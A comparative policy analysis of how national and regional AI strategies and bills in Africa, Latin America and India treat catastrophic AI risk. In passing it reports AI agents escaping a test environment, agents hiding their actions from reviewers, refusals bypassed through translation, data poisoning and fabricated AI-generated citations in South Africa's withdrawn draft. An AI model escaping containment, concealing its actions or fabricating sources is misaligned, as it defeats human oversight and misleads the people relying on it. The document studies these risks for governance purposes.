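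The strategy refers to the wider debate on AI safety. It describes Britain's approach to AI as "safety-based" and summarises the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park as a call to identify AI risks and make policy in light of them. It also summarises the African Union's strategy, including its codes of conduct, technical standards and national AI councils, but omits its clause on existential risk.

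### The Kenyan AI bill

Kenya has no law specifically about AI. Senator Karen Nyamu has proposed one, and the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) records that it was published on 19 February and first read in the Senate on 2 April. The bill's stated purpose is to promote innovation and the ethical, transparent and accountable use of AI, and to protect human rights, data and public welfare.

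Kenya's AI bill borrows heavily from the European Union's AI Act, according to TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026). Like the Act, it sorts AI into four tiers of risk, as Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) explains. The Act bans practices in the top tier and imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, such as an assessment of whether they meet legal requirements. It sets transparency rules for limited-risk systems and only voluntary codes for minimal-risk ones.

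Tiers of this kind mostly address deployment risk. A simple program that ranks hospital patients could be high-risk because of how the hospital uses it, while a frontier model sold as a general assistant could fall into a lower tier even if it could help someone attack a power grid. The European Union regulates the most capable general-purpose models under rules separate from its four tiers, so a country that copied only the tiers would leave those rules out.

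The bill's main institution would be an independent AI Commissioner. TechCabal reports that the Commissioner could inspect AI systems, obtain training data, investigate complaints and keep a public register of high-risk systems. Afriwise's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) also lists powers to enter premises and impose fines, and warns that such broad powers could lead to disproportionate or inconsistent enforcement.

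The power to inspect is the most useful part for addressing catastrophic risk. Unlike India's safety institute, a Kenyan commissioner could examine a system without being invited. But the office would need staff who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and it would have no powers outside Kenya. It might have more influence over foreign developers through the Kenyan companies and ministries that use their models.

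Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 is not yet law. It concerns county governments, so the National Assembly has to consider it as well as the Senate. In June, EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, proposing a formal framework* (2026) was still advising companies on what would change if parliament passed it.

### Kenya in the network of AI safety institutes

Kenya's most direct work on frontier AI is outside both the strategy and the bill. In November 2024, Kenya joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at its launch in San Francisco. It was "the first and only African country" in the group, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy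 for technology, represented the country.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* commits members to research on the "risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems" and to common methods for testing them. The Kenya News Agency reported that participants at the first meeting discussed synthetic content, tests of foundation models and the risks of advanced systems. Kenya's strategy mostly lacks this vocabulary of model risk.

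Kenya also took part in a joint exercise testing how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages, described in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, and Canada, the European Union, France and South Korea also joined. This research matters for misuse as well as fairness, because if a model refuses to help with a cyberattack in English but agrees in another language, an attacker can get help by translating the request. A country with many languages can contribute to this research without owning a frontier model.

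The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name without the word "safety".

Kenya's strategy appeared about four months after the San Francisco meeting. Its review of international AI politics mentions the Group of Seven's principles and the Bletchley Declaration, but not the network that Kenya had just helped to found. The envoy's work and the ministry's strategy seem to have developed mostly independently of each other.

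Kenya's separate national AI policy could bring them together. According to iAfrica, the process began in late 2025 with a national workshop, and a committee of experts from universities, civil society, government, startups and international partners is to provide technical leadership. Wilfred Omondi, an adviser at the British High Commission, said Britain's role was to finance the process and offer expertise where needed. In September 2026, policymakers and researchers at Daystar University heard the main findings of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*). If the policy leaves out loss of control and biological weapons, it will not be because information about them was unavailable.

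### Nigeria's strategy and its risk framework

Nigeria's national centre for AI and robotics (NCAIR) published its *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) in September 2025, with objectives for 2025 to 2029. According to TechEconomy's *Tijani* (2026), the communications minister, Bosun Tijani, said in March 2026 that the strategy was ready for rollout. It still awaited the National Assembly's final approval, which was expected within weeks.

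Nigeria plans more bodies and frameworks for managing risk than Rwanda set out in 2023. The OECD's summary lists an independent regulator, an AI Ethics Expert Group and a National AI Risk Management Framework that covers "economic, ethical, societal, and technical risks". The framework is a measure, and the regulator could be the responsible body. But the four classes are broad enough to fit almost any risk. Loss of control could count as a technical risk and a disinformation campaign as a societal one, but neither term shows that the framework was meant to address catastrophes.

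IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* gives a slightly narrower description. It says the framework in the 2024 version of the strategy was meant to reduce the negative effects of AI "deployment and use". That wording leaves out training, during which some of the OpenAI agents described earlier first got onto the internet.

The strategy's sources on risk include the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the United States' standards agency. Buza and Taha (2026) identify this framework as one of the strategy's models, alongside UNESCO's Recommendation. The strategy also cites a KPMG survey on AI risk, an article for accountants on mitigating it, and a World Economic Forum article on the biggest risks to businesses. Other sources concern bias and the unintended consequences of AI in health care. These works all appear among the last 44 of the strategy's 73 references, and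 no title in that group mentions weapons, loss of control, extinction or the AI safety summits.

The list of acronyms in the Government of Nigeria's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024), the earlier draft, also reflects risk as company managers usually see it. It has entries for "large language model" and "Chief Risk Officer" but none for artificial general intelligence. In this view, a system makes mistakes, treats customers unfairly or breaks a rule, and someone inside the organisation is responsible for fixing it. This works well for a bank's lending software but is harder to apply to an attack by a stranger using a foreign model, because no Nigerian manager is in charge of the attacker or the model.

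Titles and acronyms are only indirect evidence of what the main text says, and a short passage on autonomous systems would not need its own reference. Some of the research was 15 months old when the final strategy came out, since the web sources in this part of the reference list that have an access date were all accessed on 13 June 2024.

NCAIR lists 151 contributors to Nigeria's strategy, including at least 20 from the frontier developers Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Huawei. Four came from UNESCO and many more from Nigerian universities, banks and startups. The list includes no AI safety institute. It does not record what each contributor proposed, so it is unclear whether anyone raised catastrophic risk.

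Nigeria's parliament may settle some of the details. Lawmakers combined several earlier AI bills in December 2024 and received another in 2025, according to IAPP. Buza and Taha note that by August 2026 Nigeria was considering several proposals but had not passed a separate AI law.

### Rwanda's policy for an innovation hub

Rwanda approved its National AI Policy in April 2023 (International Science Council, 2026), about half a year before the Bletchley summit. The policy therefore predates governments' shared vocabulary for frontier risks, although researchers had been discussing those risks for years.

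The *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) from Rwanda's ICT ministry, MINICT, presents the country as a future "leading African Innovation Hub". It proposes a "Rwanda AI Programme" in which companies and researchers would work on problems set by industry and government. allAfrica reported in 2023 that the state would also invest in AI companies alongside specialist funds.

A country that attracts companies with new AI products will often be among the first places where those products go wrong. Rwanda's MINICT accepts that the benefits of AI are "inextricably connected with risks which require ethical principles and precautions". However, only one of the policy's six priority areas, "practical ethical guidelines", counts as a safeguard in the OECD's summary. The other five are meant to enable or accelerate AI.

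The guidelines are based on the idea that "ethical and safety precautions" are necessary so that AI products benefit citizens and do not cause harm, as quoted by allAfrica. Safety in this sense is a quality of a finished product. An official could use the guidelines to reject a farming app that gives bad advice, but they would be little help in judging whether a general-purpose model can plan a cyberattack.

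The policy has five ethical principles, which iAfrica lists as beneficence, non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. In ethical frameworks of this sort, autonomy means people's freedom to make their own decisions. Non-maleficence and autonomy could both support a rule against systems that escape human control, but neither mentions that danger. The safeguard and the principles also do not mention large-scale misuse or existential risk.

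Rwanda's ambition could help with safety testing. A government that offers companies money, data and access to public services could require them in return to share the results of tests for dangerous abilities, report any incidents and provide a reliable way to switch the system off. But a company with many other markets might refuse.

Rwanda's 2023 policy recommended a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry to coordinate its implementation. Rwanda has since chosen a standalone AI agency, whose work covers development, innovation, adoption, investment and governance, according to iAfrica. This gives AI more weight in government, but it also makes one agency responsible for both attracting AI companies and restraining them. Those two jobs could conflict if, for example, a valuable investor wanted to try out a risky system.

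### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa's AI policy began with a national government summit in April 2024 and a draft framework that August (Acts Online, *Withdrawal of Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The Cabinet approved the draft policy on 25 March and 1 April 2026 (Nozulela, *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*, 2026). The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published it on 10 April for 60 days of public comment. The government expected to finish the policy by the end of the 2026/2027 financial year and to introduce sector plans from 2027/2028 (Fasken, *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment*, 2026).

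Journalists at News24 then found that several of the academic journals cited in the draft did not exist. An internal review confirmed this, and the minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April. At least 10% of the academic references were fictitious, according to DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026). The government acknowledged that AI-generated citations were the most plausible explanation, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026).

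This was an ordinary chatbot failure, far less serious than loss of control, but it shows how human review can fail. Officials prepared the document and the Cabinet approved it, yet the false references reached the public. A search for each title would have exposed them, without special access or technical knowledge. Reviewers who miss an invented journal would find it much harder to notice an AI agent hiding its actions.

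Even before its withdrawal, the draft was a weak guide to what South Africa would do about advanced AI. UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) quotes the department calling it a "work-in-progress" and a "point of departure". ITWeb (2026) reports that the formal notice of 12 June withdrew the draft "in its entirety". No provision of the draft on misuse, loss of control or existential risk therefore has any force. After that notice, the August 2024 framework was the only remaining document in the series, and it too was only a draft.

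The delay hinders work on catastrophic risk, whatever the draft contained. Without an adopted policy, the department has no agreed list of AI risks that other ministries could expand to include dangerous models, and the plans for individual sectors have no common basis. Existing laws against cybercrime and weapons still apply, as they do in India.

### What explains the differences

| Country | Text and status | What "safety" means | Large-scale misuse | Loss of control and existential risk |
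|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Strategy, March 2025; AI bill before parliament | Trustworthy systems that run securely and ethically | Cyberattacks named; task force planned | Not among the listed concerns or challenges |
| Nigeria | Strategy, September 2025; parliamentary approval pending in March 2026 | Management of economic, ethical, societal and technical risks | Not named as a risk class | Not named as risk classes |
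| Rwanda | Policy, approved April 2023 | Precautions so that products do not harm citizens | Not named in the safeguard or principles | Not named in the safeguard or principles |
| South Africa | Draft policy, withdrawn April 2026 | No adopted meaning | No adopted provision | No adopted provision |

The date of drafting explains some of this. Rwanda's strategy was written before the summit that Kenya's cites. But later strategies did not always pay more attention to frontier AI. Nigeria published its strategy six months after Kenya and still divided risk into four general classes, perhaps because much of its research dated from mid-2024.

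Outside advisers are a less convincing explanation. The German development agency GIZ supported both Rwanda's policy and Kenya's strategy, yet only the Kenyan text has a plan for AI-related cyber threats. Rwanda also had help from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, but its policy's only safeguard is ethical guidelines. Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, helped to pay for Kenya's strategy, and the Government of Kenya ranked development partners among the stakeholders with the most interest and influence. None of these facts shows that an adviser added or removed a clause on catastrophic risk, and they are equally consistent with advisers supporting whatever the government wanted to write.

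Kenya has had the most contact with the safety summits and institutes. This contact affected its strategy, which mentions both but treats them as developments abroad. In San Francisco, Thigo's delegation discussed tests of advanced models, while the ministry's working group at home had set its priorities through interviews, workshops and town halls. Attending a summit probably changes a national strategy only if the people who attend also help to write it.

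A fourth explanation fits the Kenyan task force better. Kenya already had a cybercrime law and a national committee to coordinate work on cybercrime, so the strategy could add AI to work the state was already doing. Kenya had no agency for AI systems that escape human control. If this explanation is right, other governments' AI strategies should also be most specific about cyberattacks and least specific about loss of control. Four countries, one of them without an adopted text, are too few to show whether it is right.

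## Advanced AI in Brazilian, Chilean and other Latin American national policy

Brazil's AI bill goes further than the regional declarations that Brazil signed. It would require developers of some general-purpose models to document their safety tests before a commercial release, and a regulator would enforce this. The Senate approved the bill, but the lower house had not voted on it by November 2026. Chile's bill was also still pending, and the government wanted to replace much of it.

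### Brazil's plan for 2024–2028

Brazil's AI plan is mainly an investment programme of about R$23 billion. The Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024) lists advanced language models in Portuguese, trained on national data, among the plan's aims. *Final Version* (2025), a notice from LNCC, a national computing laboratory, adds a supercomputer that would rank among the world's five most powerful. Brazil therefore wants to develop advanced models as well as use them.

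Regulation and governance receive R$103.25 million, less than 0.5% of the total, according to MCTI, the science ministry. The actions listed on gov.br include guides to responsible AI, an observatory and a R$40 million national centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI. The centre would be a natural place to test models for dangerous abilities. On the four questions, the actions therefore offer a possible measure and a possible body, but none of their titles mentions a catastrophic risk such as misuse or loss of control.

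### Risk tiers and autonomous weapons in Brazil's bill

Brazil's Senate approved bill PL 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025, according to the Senado Federal. The details below come from the version that the bill's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, presented in *Complementação de Voto* shortly before the vote, so the adopted wording may differ in places.

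Vilela, in an article on the vote, counts four levels of risk in the bill: excessive, high, medium and low. The bill would ban excessive-risk systems, including systems meant to manipulate people into causing harm, government scoring of citizens' social behaviour and most real-time biometric identification in public. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, medical diagnosis and the safety equipment of water and power networks. Companies would have to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before putting them on the market. CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, points out that the bill would impose few duties on other systems unless they are generative or general-purpose.

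Some of the bans depend on the developer's intention. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a network of digital rights groups, wanted to delete the words "with the purpose of" from the ban on manipulative systems, because purpose is subjective and hard to prove. A similar condition would make it hard to ban a dangerous general-purpose model, since a company that sells a general assistant does not intend it to help anyone attack a dam.

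One of the bill's bans applies whatever the developer intended. It prohibits any system that makes it possible to produce child sexual abuse material. This ban depends on what a system can do, and legislators could write a similar one for biological weapons or attacks on power grids.

The bill also bans autonomous weapons, which Gomes defines as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. But the bill does not apply to systems developed and used exclusively for national defence, so the armed forces could still build such weapons. The ban would mainly restrict police forces, private security companies and systems with both military and civilian uses.

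### "Systemic risk" and general-purpose models

The original bill, the Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), included the mitigation of "systemic risks" among its principles. Gomes's version refers only to "risks and harm" in that principle, but it adds a definition of systemic risk as potential adverse effects of a general-purpose or generative system that have a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. Batista's *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (2025) quotes the same definition from the text before the Chamber, so it survived the Senate vote.

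The European Union's AI Act uses the same term but ties it to especially powerful models. The Brazilian definition has no capability test and no minimum scale of harm. A model that spreads false accusations against a minority could qualify. The definition doesn't name large-scale misuse, but it could also cover a model that helps a terrorist group poison a water supply, because life is a fundamental right too.

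Developers of general-purpose and generative systems would have to assess the risks they expect, including systemic risk. For other AI systems, this preliminary assessment would only be good practice. If there is a systemic risk, the developer would have to document its tests, how it manages reasonably foreseeable risks, and any dangers it could not remove before releasing the model commercially. These duties would also apply to free and open-source models.

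The developer makes the first assessment, and nothing in these articles stops it from releasing a model whose remaining dangers it has documented. The regulator can also simplify or waive the duties. Gomes gives the coordinating role to the national data protection authority, which would need new expertise to judge whether a model can help someone attack a power station.

Articles 1 to 49 do not mention AI systems that escape human control. The closest provisions are the criteria for adding new high-risk uses, which include irreversible harm, systemic harm to cybersecurity, and opacity that makes a system hard to control or supervise. Gomes wants the human supervisors of high-risk systems to prioritise irreversible impacts. He rejected an amendment to exempt court systems under human supervision from the high-risk list, because people may trust an AI system's results too much.

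The bill made little progress in 2026. In June, Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, postponed the vote until he had an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported a delay until after the October elections. On 5 November, the Chamber's committee was still waiting for its rapporteur's opinion and no vote was scheduled, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), an automated article based on the Chamber's records. Any change by the deputies would send the bill back to the Senate. If the bill becomes law, most of it would take effect 730 days after publication, but some parts, such as the copyright rules, would do so sooner.

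### Chile's policy and bill

Chile's updated AI policy has three parts: enabling conditions, development and adoption, and governance and ethics. Its action plan contains 177 initiatives and involves 14 ministries. The governance and ethics part could include work on frontier models, although its title uses the same ethics vocabulary as the ministerial declarations.

Gabriel Boric's government introduced Chile's AI bill with the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), dated 7 May. Semanario Local lists the bill's four risk categories as unacceptable, high, moderate and no evident risk. In the 2024 text, "unacceptable" refers to banned uses, such as subliminal manipulation and general social scoring, and not to the number of people a system could harm. Companies would classify their own systems using an official list, and the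 systems would not need certification before entering the market.

This method classifies AI systems by use rather than by the model's capabilities. Aisén Etcheverry, the science minister at the time, explained it by contrasting an algorithm meant to influence emotions with one meant to recommend music. The same model could run both services, but they would fall into different categories. A general assistant with a dangerous ability might therefore face few duties, as it might under the tiers in Kenya's bill.

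Centro de Políticas Públicas UC (2025), a university policy centre, proposed dropping the risk categories and applying technical standards to how developers build models. Such standards could apply during training, before anyone has decided how a model will be used. They would reduce catastrophic risk only if they included tests for dangerous abilities.

President José Antonio Kast's government also wanted to drop the categories, but its aim was to encourage investment. Its science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the earlier bill "incongruous" and looked to the United States and Singapore for a model, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). The planned replacement would also remove the AI-specific penalties (Corvalán, 2026, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*).

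According to Gandolfi's *Ley de IA en Chile* (2026), Chile's AI bill passed a general vote on 26 October 2026, but legislators had not yet debated its individual articles. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026) reports that the bill still had four risk levels and that senators had until 4 December to propose amendments.

### Peru and Argentina

Peru already has an AI law, a 2023 statute that promotes AI for economic and social development and calls for risk-based security standards but does not mention loss of control or existential risk. The regulation that followed in 2025 bans AI with autonomous lethal capacity in civilian settings, but the ban does not cover military weapons.

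Argentina's 2023 public-sector recommendations on trustworthy AI state that an algorithm has no self-determination or agency to make decisions freely, so people cannot assign responsibility to it. This prevents an official from blaming a computer for a bad decision. But loss of control does not require free will, since training could reward an AI agent for behaviour that its operators cannot stop.

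The table applies the four questions to catastrophic risk in each country's main text.

| Text | Named? | Explained? | Measure? | Body responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's bill | Autonomous weapons; other misuse only within "systemic risk" | Only as harm to fundamental rights | Weapons ban, documented tests, incident reports | Data protection authority and sector regulators |
| Chile's bill | Not in the risk categories | No | Classification by use, aimed at other harms | None for this risk |
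| Peru's law and regulation | Only lethal autonomy in civilian settings | No | Ban | Digital government secretariat |
| Argentina's recommendations | No | No | General human oversight | None for this risk |

### A foreign model that can help plan an attack

Suppose a developer in California releases a model that can find weak points in a power grid and plan an attack on them. A local software company pays for access and builds the model into an assistant for electricity engineers. An attacker then uses the assistant to plan a blackout. The table shows what would apply if both bills became law in the versions described above.

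| Moment | Brazil | Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Training and laboratory tests | Exempt | No certification, and no use to classify yet |
| Before release | The developer assesses systemic risk and documents its tests and the remaining dangers | A covered company classifies its system by use |
| Building the assistant | The developer helps the local company reduce risks | The local company handles reports, traceability and bias checks |
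| After the attack | The companies involved report a serious incident, and the authority can order remedies | Fines, if a covered company broke its duties |

Brazil's duty to document tests before release is the most useful of these, because it applies before an attack and falls on the company that knows the model best. But the preliminary assessment has to consider "reasonably expected" uses, and a developer could argue that it did not expect anyone to attack a power grid. The later duty to document "reasonably foreseeable" risks is harder to avoid, since AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure are a well-known danger.

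Neither Brazil's AI bill nor Chile's would clearly apply to a developer in California. The Rio Times reports that it is unsettled whether Brazil's bill applies to developers in the United States. Chile's bill covers foreign companies domiciled in Chile, according to CNN Chile, so a developer that only sold access over the internet might have no duties under it.

The local company would then have duties it could not properly carry out. In *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial*, a letter to a Chilean newspaper, the lawyer Navarro Salman argues that the bill requires local operators to provide information that only foreign developers have. He adds that the government's replacement, with its strict liability and compulsory insurance, would make these operators pay for systems they cannot inspect. His criticism applies to this example because the local company could check its assistant for bias and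 still not know that the model could plan a blackout.

### Dangers that arise before deployment

A law that classifies AI systems by their use has nothing to classify while a model is in training, because the model has no customers and may have no settled purpose. If the model's agents break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did, or thieves copy the model, the damage can happen before the law applies.

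Brazil's bill makes this gap explicit by exempting research, testing and development before a system enters the market, except for tests in real conditions. Gomes widened the exemption to emphasise that the law is mainly about using AI. He also rejected amendments that would have removed design and development from the law, arguing that it should cover every phase. In practice, the exemption would still exclude most laboratory work. This matters for Brazil's own plans too, because a publicly funded Portuguese-language model could cause problems during training, as a foreign one could.

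Supporters of the bill can reply that the duties on general-purpose models close part of the gap. A developer that must document its tests before release has to look for dangerous abilities before any customer chooses a use, and has a reason to start during training, when problems are easier to fix. This is an advantage over rules based only on use, but the duty applies only if the developer plans to release the model. A company could keep a dangerous model for its own research without documenting anything, and a model that escaped during testing would do so too early for the duty to help.

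Batista proposed defining an "adverse event" as a failure or unexpected behaviour that reveals a risk, even if no harm follows, and requiring monitoring that detects incidents and emerging risks. Like the glossary definition in India's Guidelines, his definition would cover near misses. But unless legislators also narrowed the research exemption, developers could still keep such events in their laboratories secret.

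## Large-scale misuse: weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation

The African Union, India and the Latin American ministers all discuss deliberate misuse of AI, mostly deepfakes, disinformation and fraud. The African Union and India also cover cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and autonomous weapons. None of them mentions AI helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, although the African Union took its list of threats from a British government paper that does.

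### Everyday misuse and large-scale misuse

Most misuse of AI consists of small crimes. A fraudster clones a woman's voice and asks her parents for money, or a student makes fake nude images of a classmate. Each act harms a few people, though the total harm can be enormous. In large-scale misuse, a single act could cause mass harm, such as releasing a pathogen or shutting down a country's banks.

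Governments need different tools for frequent harms, such as voice-cloning fraud, and for catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic. Police can learn from early fraud cases how to stop later ones, but governments can't plan to learn from a first catastrophe in that way. They need to act beforehand, for example by testing what a model will help with, controlling dangerous materials and making power grids harder to break.

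Cyberattacks can be small or large in scale, since the same skills can be used to steal one person's password or black out a city. Disinformation usually does its damage gradually, by wearing down trust, but a false report of a massacre could lead to killings within hours. The African Union similarly writes that disinformation and hate speech increase violence on the continent.

### The African Union's threat list and its British source

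The African Union strategy's section on safety and security lists three groups of threats, and a footnote cites the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. The British government released the annex with two other papers in the week before the Bletchley summit, but the African Union cited only the annex. According to the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the annex drew partly on intelligence assessments, while the main paper covered societal harms, misuse and loss of control.

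The British analysts name six risks as the most significant that could appear by 2025, the last of which is "weapon instruction". They write that violent groups outside government could use generative AI to assemble knowledge for physical attacks, including with "chemical, biological and radiological weapons". Leading AI companies were building safeguards against this, but these varied in effectiveness.

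In the analysts' account, an attacker with a chatbot would still need components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to learn from a text) to make a weapon. These barriers had been falling, however, and the analysts thought AI could make them fall faster. In a separate passage on terrorists, they judged that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" continue to hinder sophisticated physical attacks through 2025, which on their scale means a probability of at least 95%.

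| Subject | UK paper, 2023 | African Union strategy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital threats | Cyberattacks, fraud, scams, impersonation, child sexual abuse images | The same five, plus technology-facilitated gender-based violence and illegal surveillance |
| Political threats | Synthetic media erodes democratic engagement and trust in government | Kept almost word for word |
| Physical threats | AI built into critical infrastructure | Kept, with military systems added |
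| Military uses of AI | Excluded from the assessment | Added, with autonomous weapons and escalation |
| Chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Among the six most significant risks | Left out |
| Terrorist use of AI | Propaganda, recruitment, funding, weapons development and attack planning | Left out |
| Likelihood | Graded on a probability scale | Left out |

The weapons passage on the British government's web page predates the African Union's strategy. The government last updated the page in April 2025, nine months after the African Union adopted the strategy, but Decision Marketing's *Govt paints grim picture of future as AI Summit looms*, a trade news story from the week before the summit, quotes the same sentence.

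The layout of the British paper may explain the omission. Its one-page summary has a bullet point for each of the three groups of threats but does not mention chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The African Union's wording follows those bullets closely, including the order of the first examples. A drafter who worked from the summary could have copied the list without seeing the passage on weapons.

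Even a drafter who read further would have had trouble fitting the passage into one of the three groups. The "physical" group covers AI built into machines and infrastructure, which might fail or come under attack. Asking a chatbot how to spread a toxin doesn't fit that group or either of the other two.

But besides copying, the African Union's drafters added three items that they thought Africa needed, so they had considered what was missing. Their acknowledgements name contributors from AFRIPOL, the Union's police cooperation body, and from its centre for research on terrorism, who could have raised the subject. The Union's public health agency, Africa CDC, is not among the contributors. The drafters introduced the list with "some of these threats include", so they did not claim that it was complete.

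Leaving out the time limit may matter as much as leaving out the weapons. The British analysts looked only as far as 2025, the year the African Union's strategy begins. They saw a "realistic possibility", or 40 to 50% on their scale, that generative AI would speed up the development of other technologies, including biotechnology. They expected any resulting increase in risk to come mostly after 2025, the period the African Union was planning for. The strategy does call for continuous assessment of safety and security risks, so officials could add biological weapons to those assessments without revising it.

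### Military AI and conflict between rivals

The African Union went beyond its source on military AI. It warns of autonomous weapons and "the broader weaponisation of AI", and describes how a faulty prediction could start a war.

Suppose two neighbouring countries each use AI to look for signs of an attack. One country's system mistakes the other's training exercise for preparations to invade, and its government moves troops to the border. The second country's system detects the troops, and its government mobilises. This mobilisation is real evidence for the first system's prediction, which was false when it was made. Each government keeps reacting to the other, and the danger grows although neither wanted a war.

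This is one of the few passages in the strategy that explain how AI could contribute to mass death. The scenario is not a clear case of misuse, since both governments use their systems as intended and the danger starts with an error. In response, the strategy proposes the expert group on peace and security and a larger African role in international talks on AI in warfare. It does not recommend that an officer check each alert against other evidence before forces move, or that rival governments keep a direct line open to ask about suspicious movements. Two African governments could agree on either measure without waiting for global talks.

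The African Union's proposals on cyberattacks are more practical. It says member states should upgrade their national cybersecurity and develop tools for analysing, auditing and protecting information systems. They can build on the Malabo Convention, the Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, which came into force in June 2023, and on the Union's common position on how international law applies in cyberspace.

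These measures fit the strategy's description of a safe and secure AI system as one that keeps out unauthorised people and does not leak data. But someone seeking help with a weapon may be a paying customer who is authorised to use an AI service. Stopping that person depends on what the model refuses to do, which the section on safety and security does not discuss.

### Deepfakes, data poisoning and weapons in India's Guidelines

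India's drafting committee divides deliberate harm between two of its six risk categories. "Malicious uses" covers deepfakes, trojan attacks made with AI tools, model or data poisoning, and adversarial inputs in critical infrastructure. "National security" covers disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and lethal autonomous weapons.

Two of the malicious uses are attacks on AI systems themselves. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the data from which a system learns. For example, a saboteur might slip false records into the training data of a system that detects faults on power lines, so that it learns to ignore a particular fault. An adversarial input, such as a slightly altered sensor reading, misleads a system that is already running. Either attack could cause a blackout, and the best defence is to protect the data and test the system against tampering. Testing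 whether a frontier model can plan an attack would not help prevent either one.

In a trojan attack, by contrast, the attacker uses AI to make or deliver malicious software disguised as something harmless. The committee's phrase could cover attacks by anyone from a petty thief to a hostile state. The national security category is clearer, since it names critical infrastructure as the target and mentions threats to public safety and national sovereignty. This is large-scale misuse in the *International AI Safety Report*'s sense, at least for cyberattacks.

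The committee does not name biological or chemical weapons in either category. The introduction to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* compares AI with nuclear energy, biotechnology and electricity as "dual-use" technologies, meaning ones that people can use for good or harm. The committee does not consider how someone might use AI to misuse biotechnology. It also mentions nuclear plants as infrastructure to protect.

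The committee's measures are most detailed for deepfakes, which it calls "a growing menace to society". It wants immediate action on them, language it does not use about cyberattacks or autonomous weapons. It recommends an expert committee to develop global standards for showing where content came from, and discusses watermarks (hidden or visible labels that identify AI-generated material) and forensic tools that trace content to a model. It concedes that determined people can get around such tools and that tracing can threaten privacy. It also identifies existing laws that prosecutors could use against impersonation and child sexual abuse material.

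For cyberattacks, the committee relies mainly on India's existing agencies and rules. Since 2022, CERT-In has required organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days. A second agency, NCIIPC, protects computer systems that critical sectors such as energy and transport depend on. The committee would add classified intelligence on AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation to the proposed incident database, and have police work with the AI Safety Institute to protect telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants.

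| Misuse | African Union | India |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation and deepfakes | Named; media literacy programmes and a law on digital platforms | Named; standards for tracing content, and existing criminal law |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | Named; stronger national cybersecurity and a centre of excellence | Named; rapid reporting, and threat intelligence in the incident database |
| Autonomous weapons | Named; expert group and international talks | Named; no specific measure |
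| Biological and chemical weapons | Not named | Not named |

The committee lists lethal autonomous weapons as a national security risk but does not say who should restrict them or how. It may have considered this a matter for the defence ministry, but its proposed institutional framework does not include that ministry.

### India's response to Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive cybersecurity work. In June, the United States imposed export controls on two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to them. Within two weeks it had restored access for more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions. This account comes from Lalitagauri Kulkarni's opinion column in Business Standard, *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic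 concerns* (2026).

If export controls restrict the strongest AI model to American institutions, Indian institutions such as banks cannot use it to find vulnerabilities in their own software before attackers do. They have to rely on weaker tools or on warnings from others. The controls may also delay attackers, but only until another developer matches the model.

By August, the Reserve Bank of India had identified AI as a new form of operational risk in its Financial Stability Report. Operational risk is the danger of losses from failed systems, human error or outside events, and banks already have to manage it. The central bank can therefore ask about AI during ordinary supervision, without a new law. But the classification doesn't cover how a bank should respond if a model finds hundreds of flaws in its software in one night.

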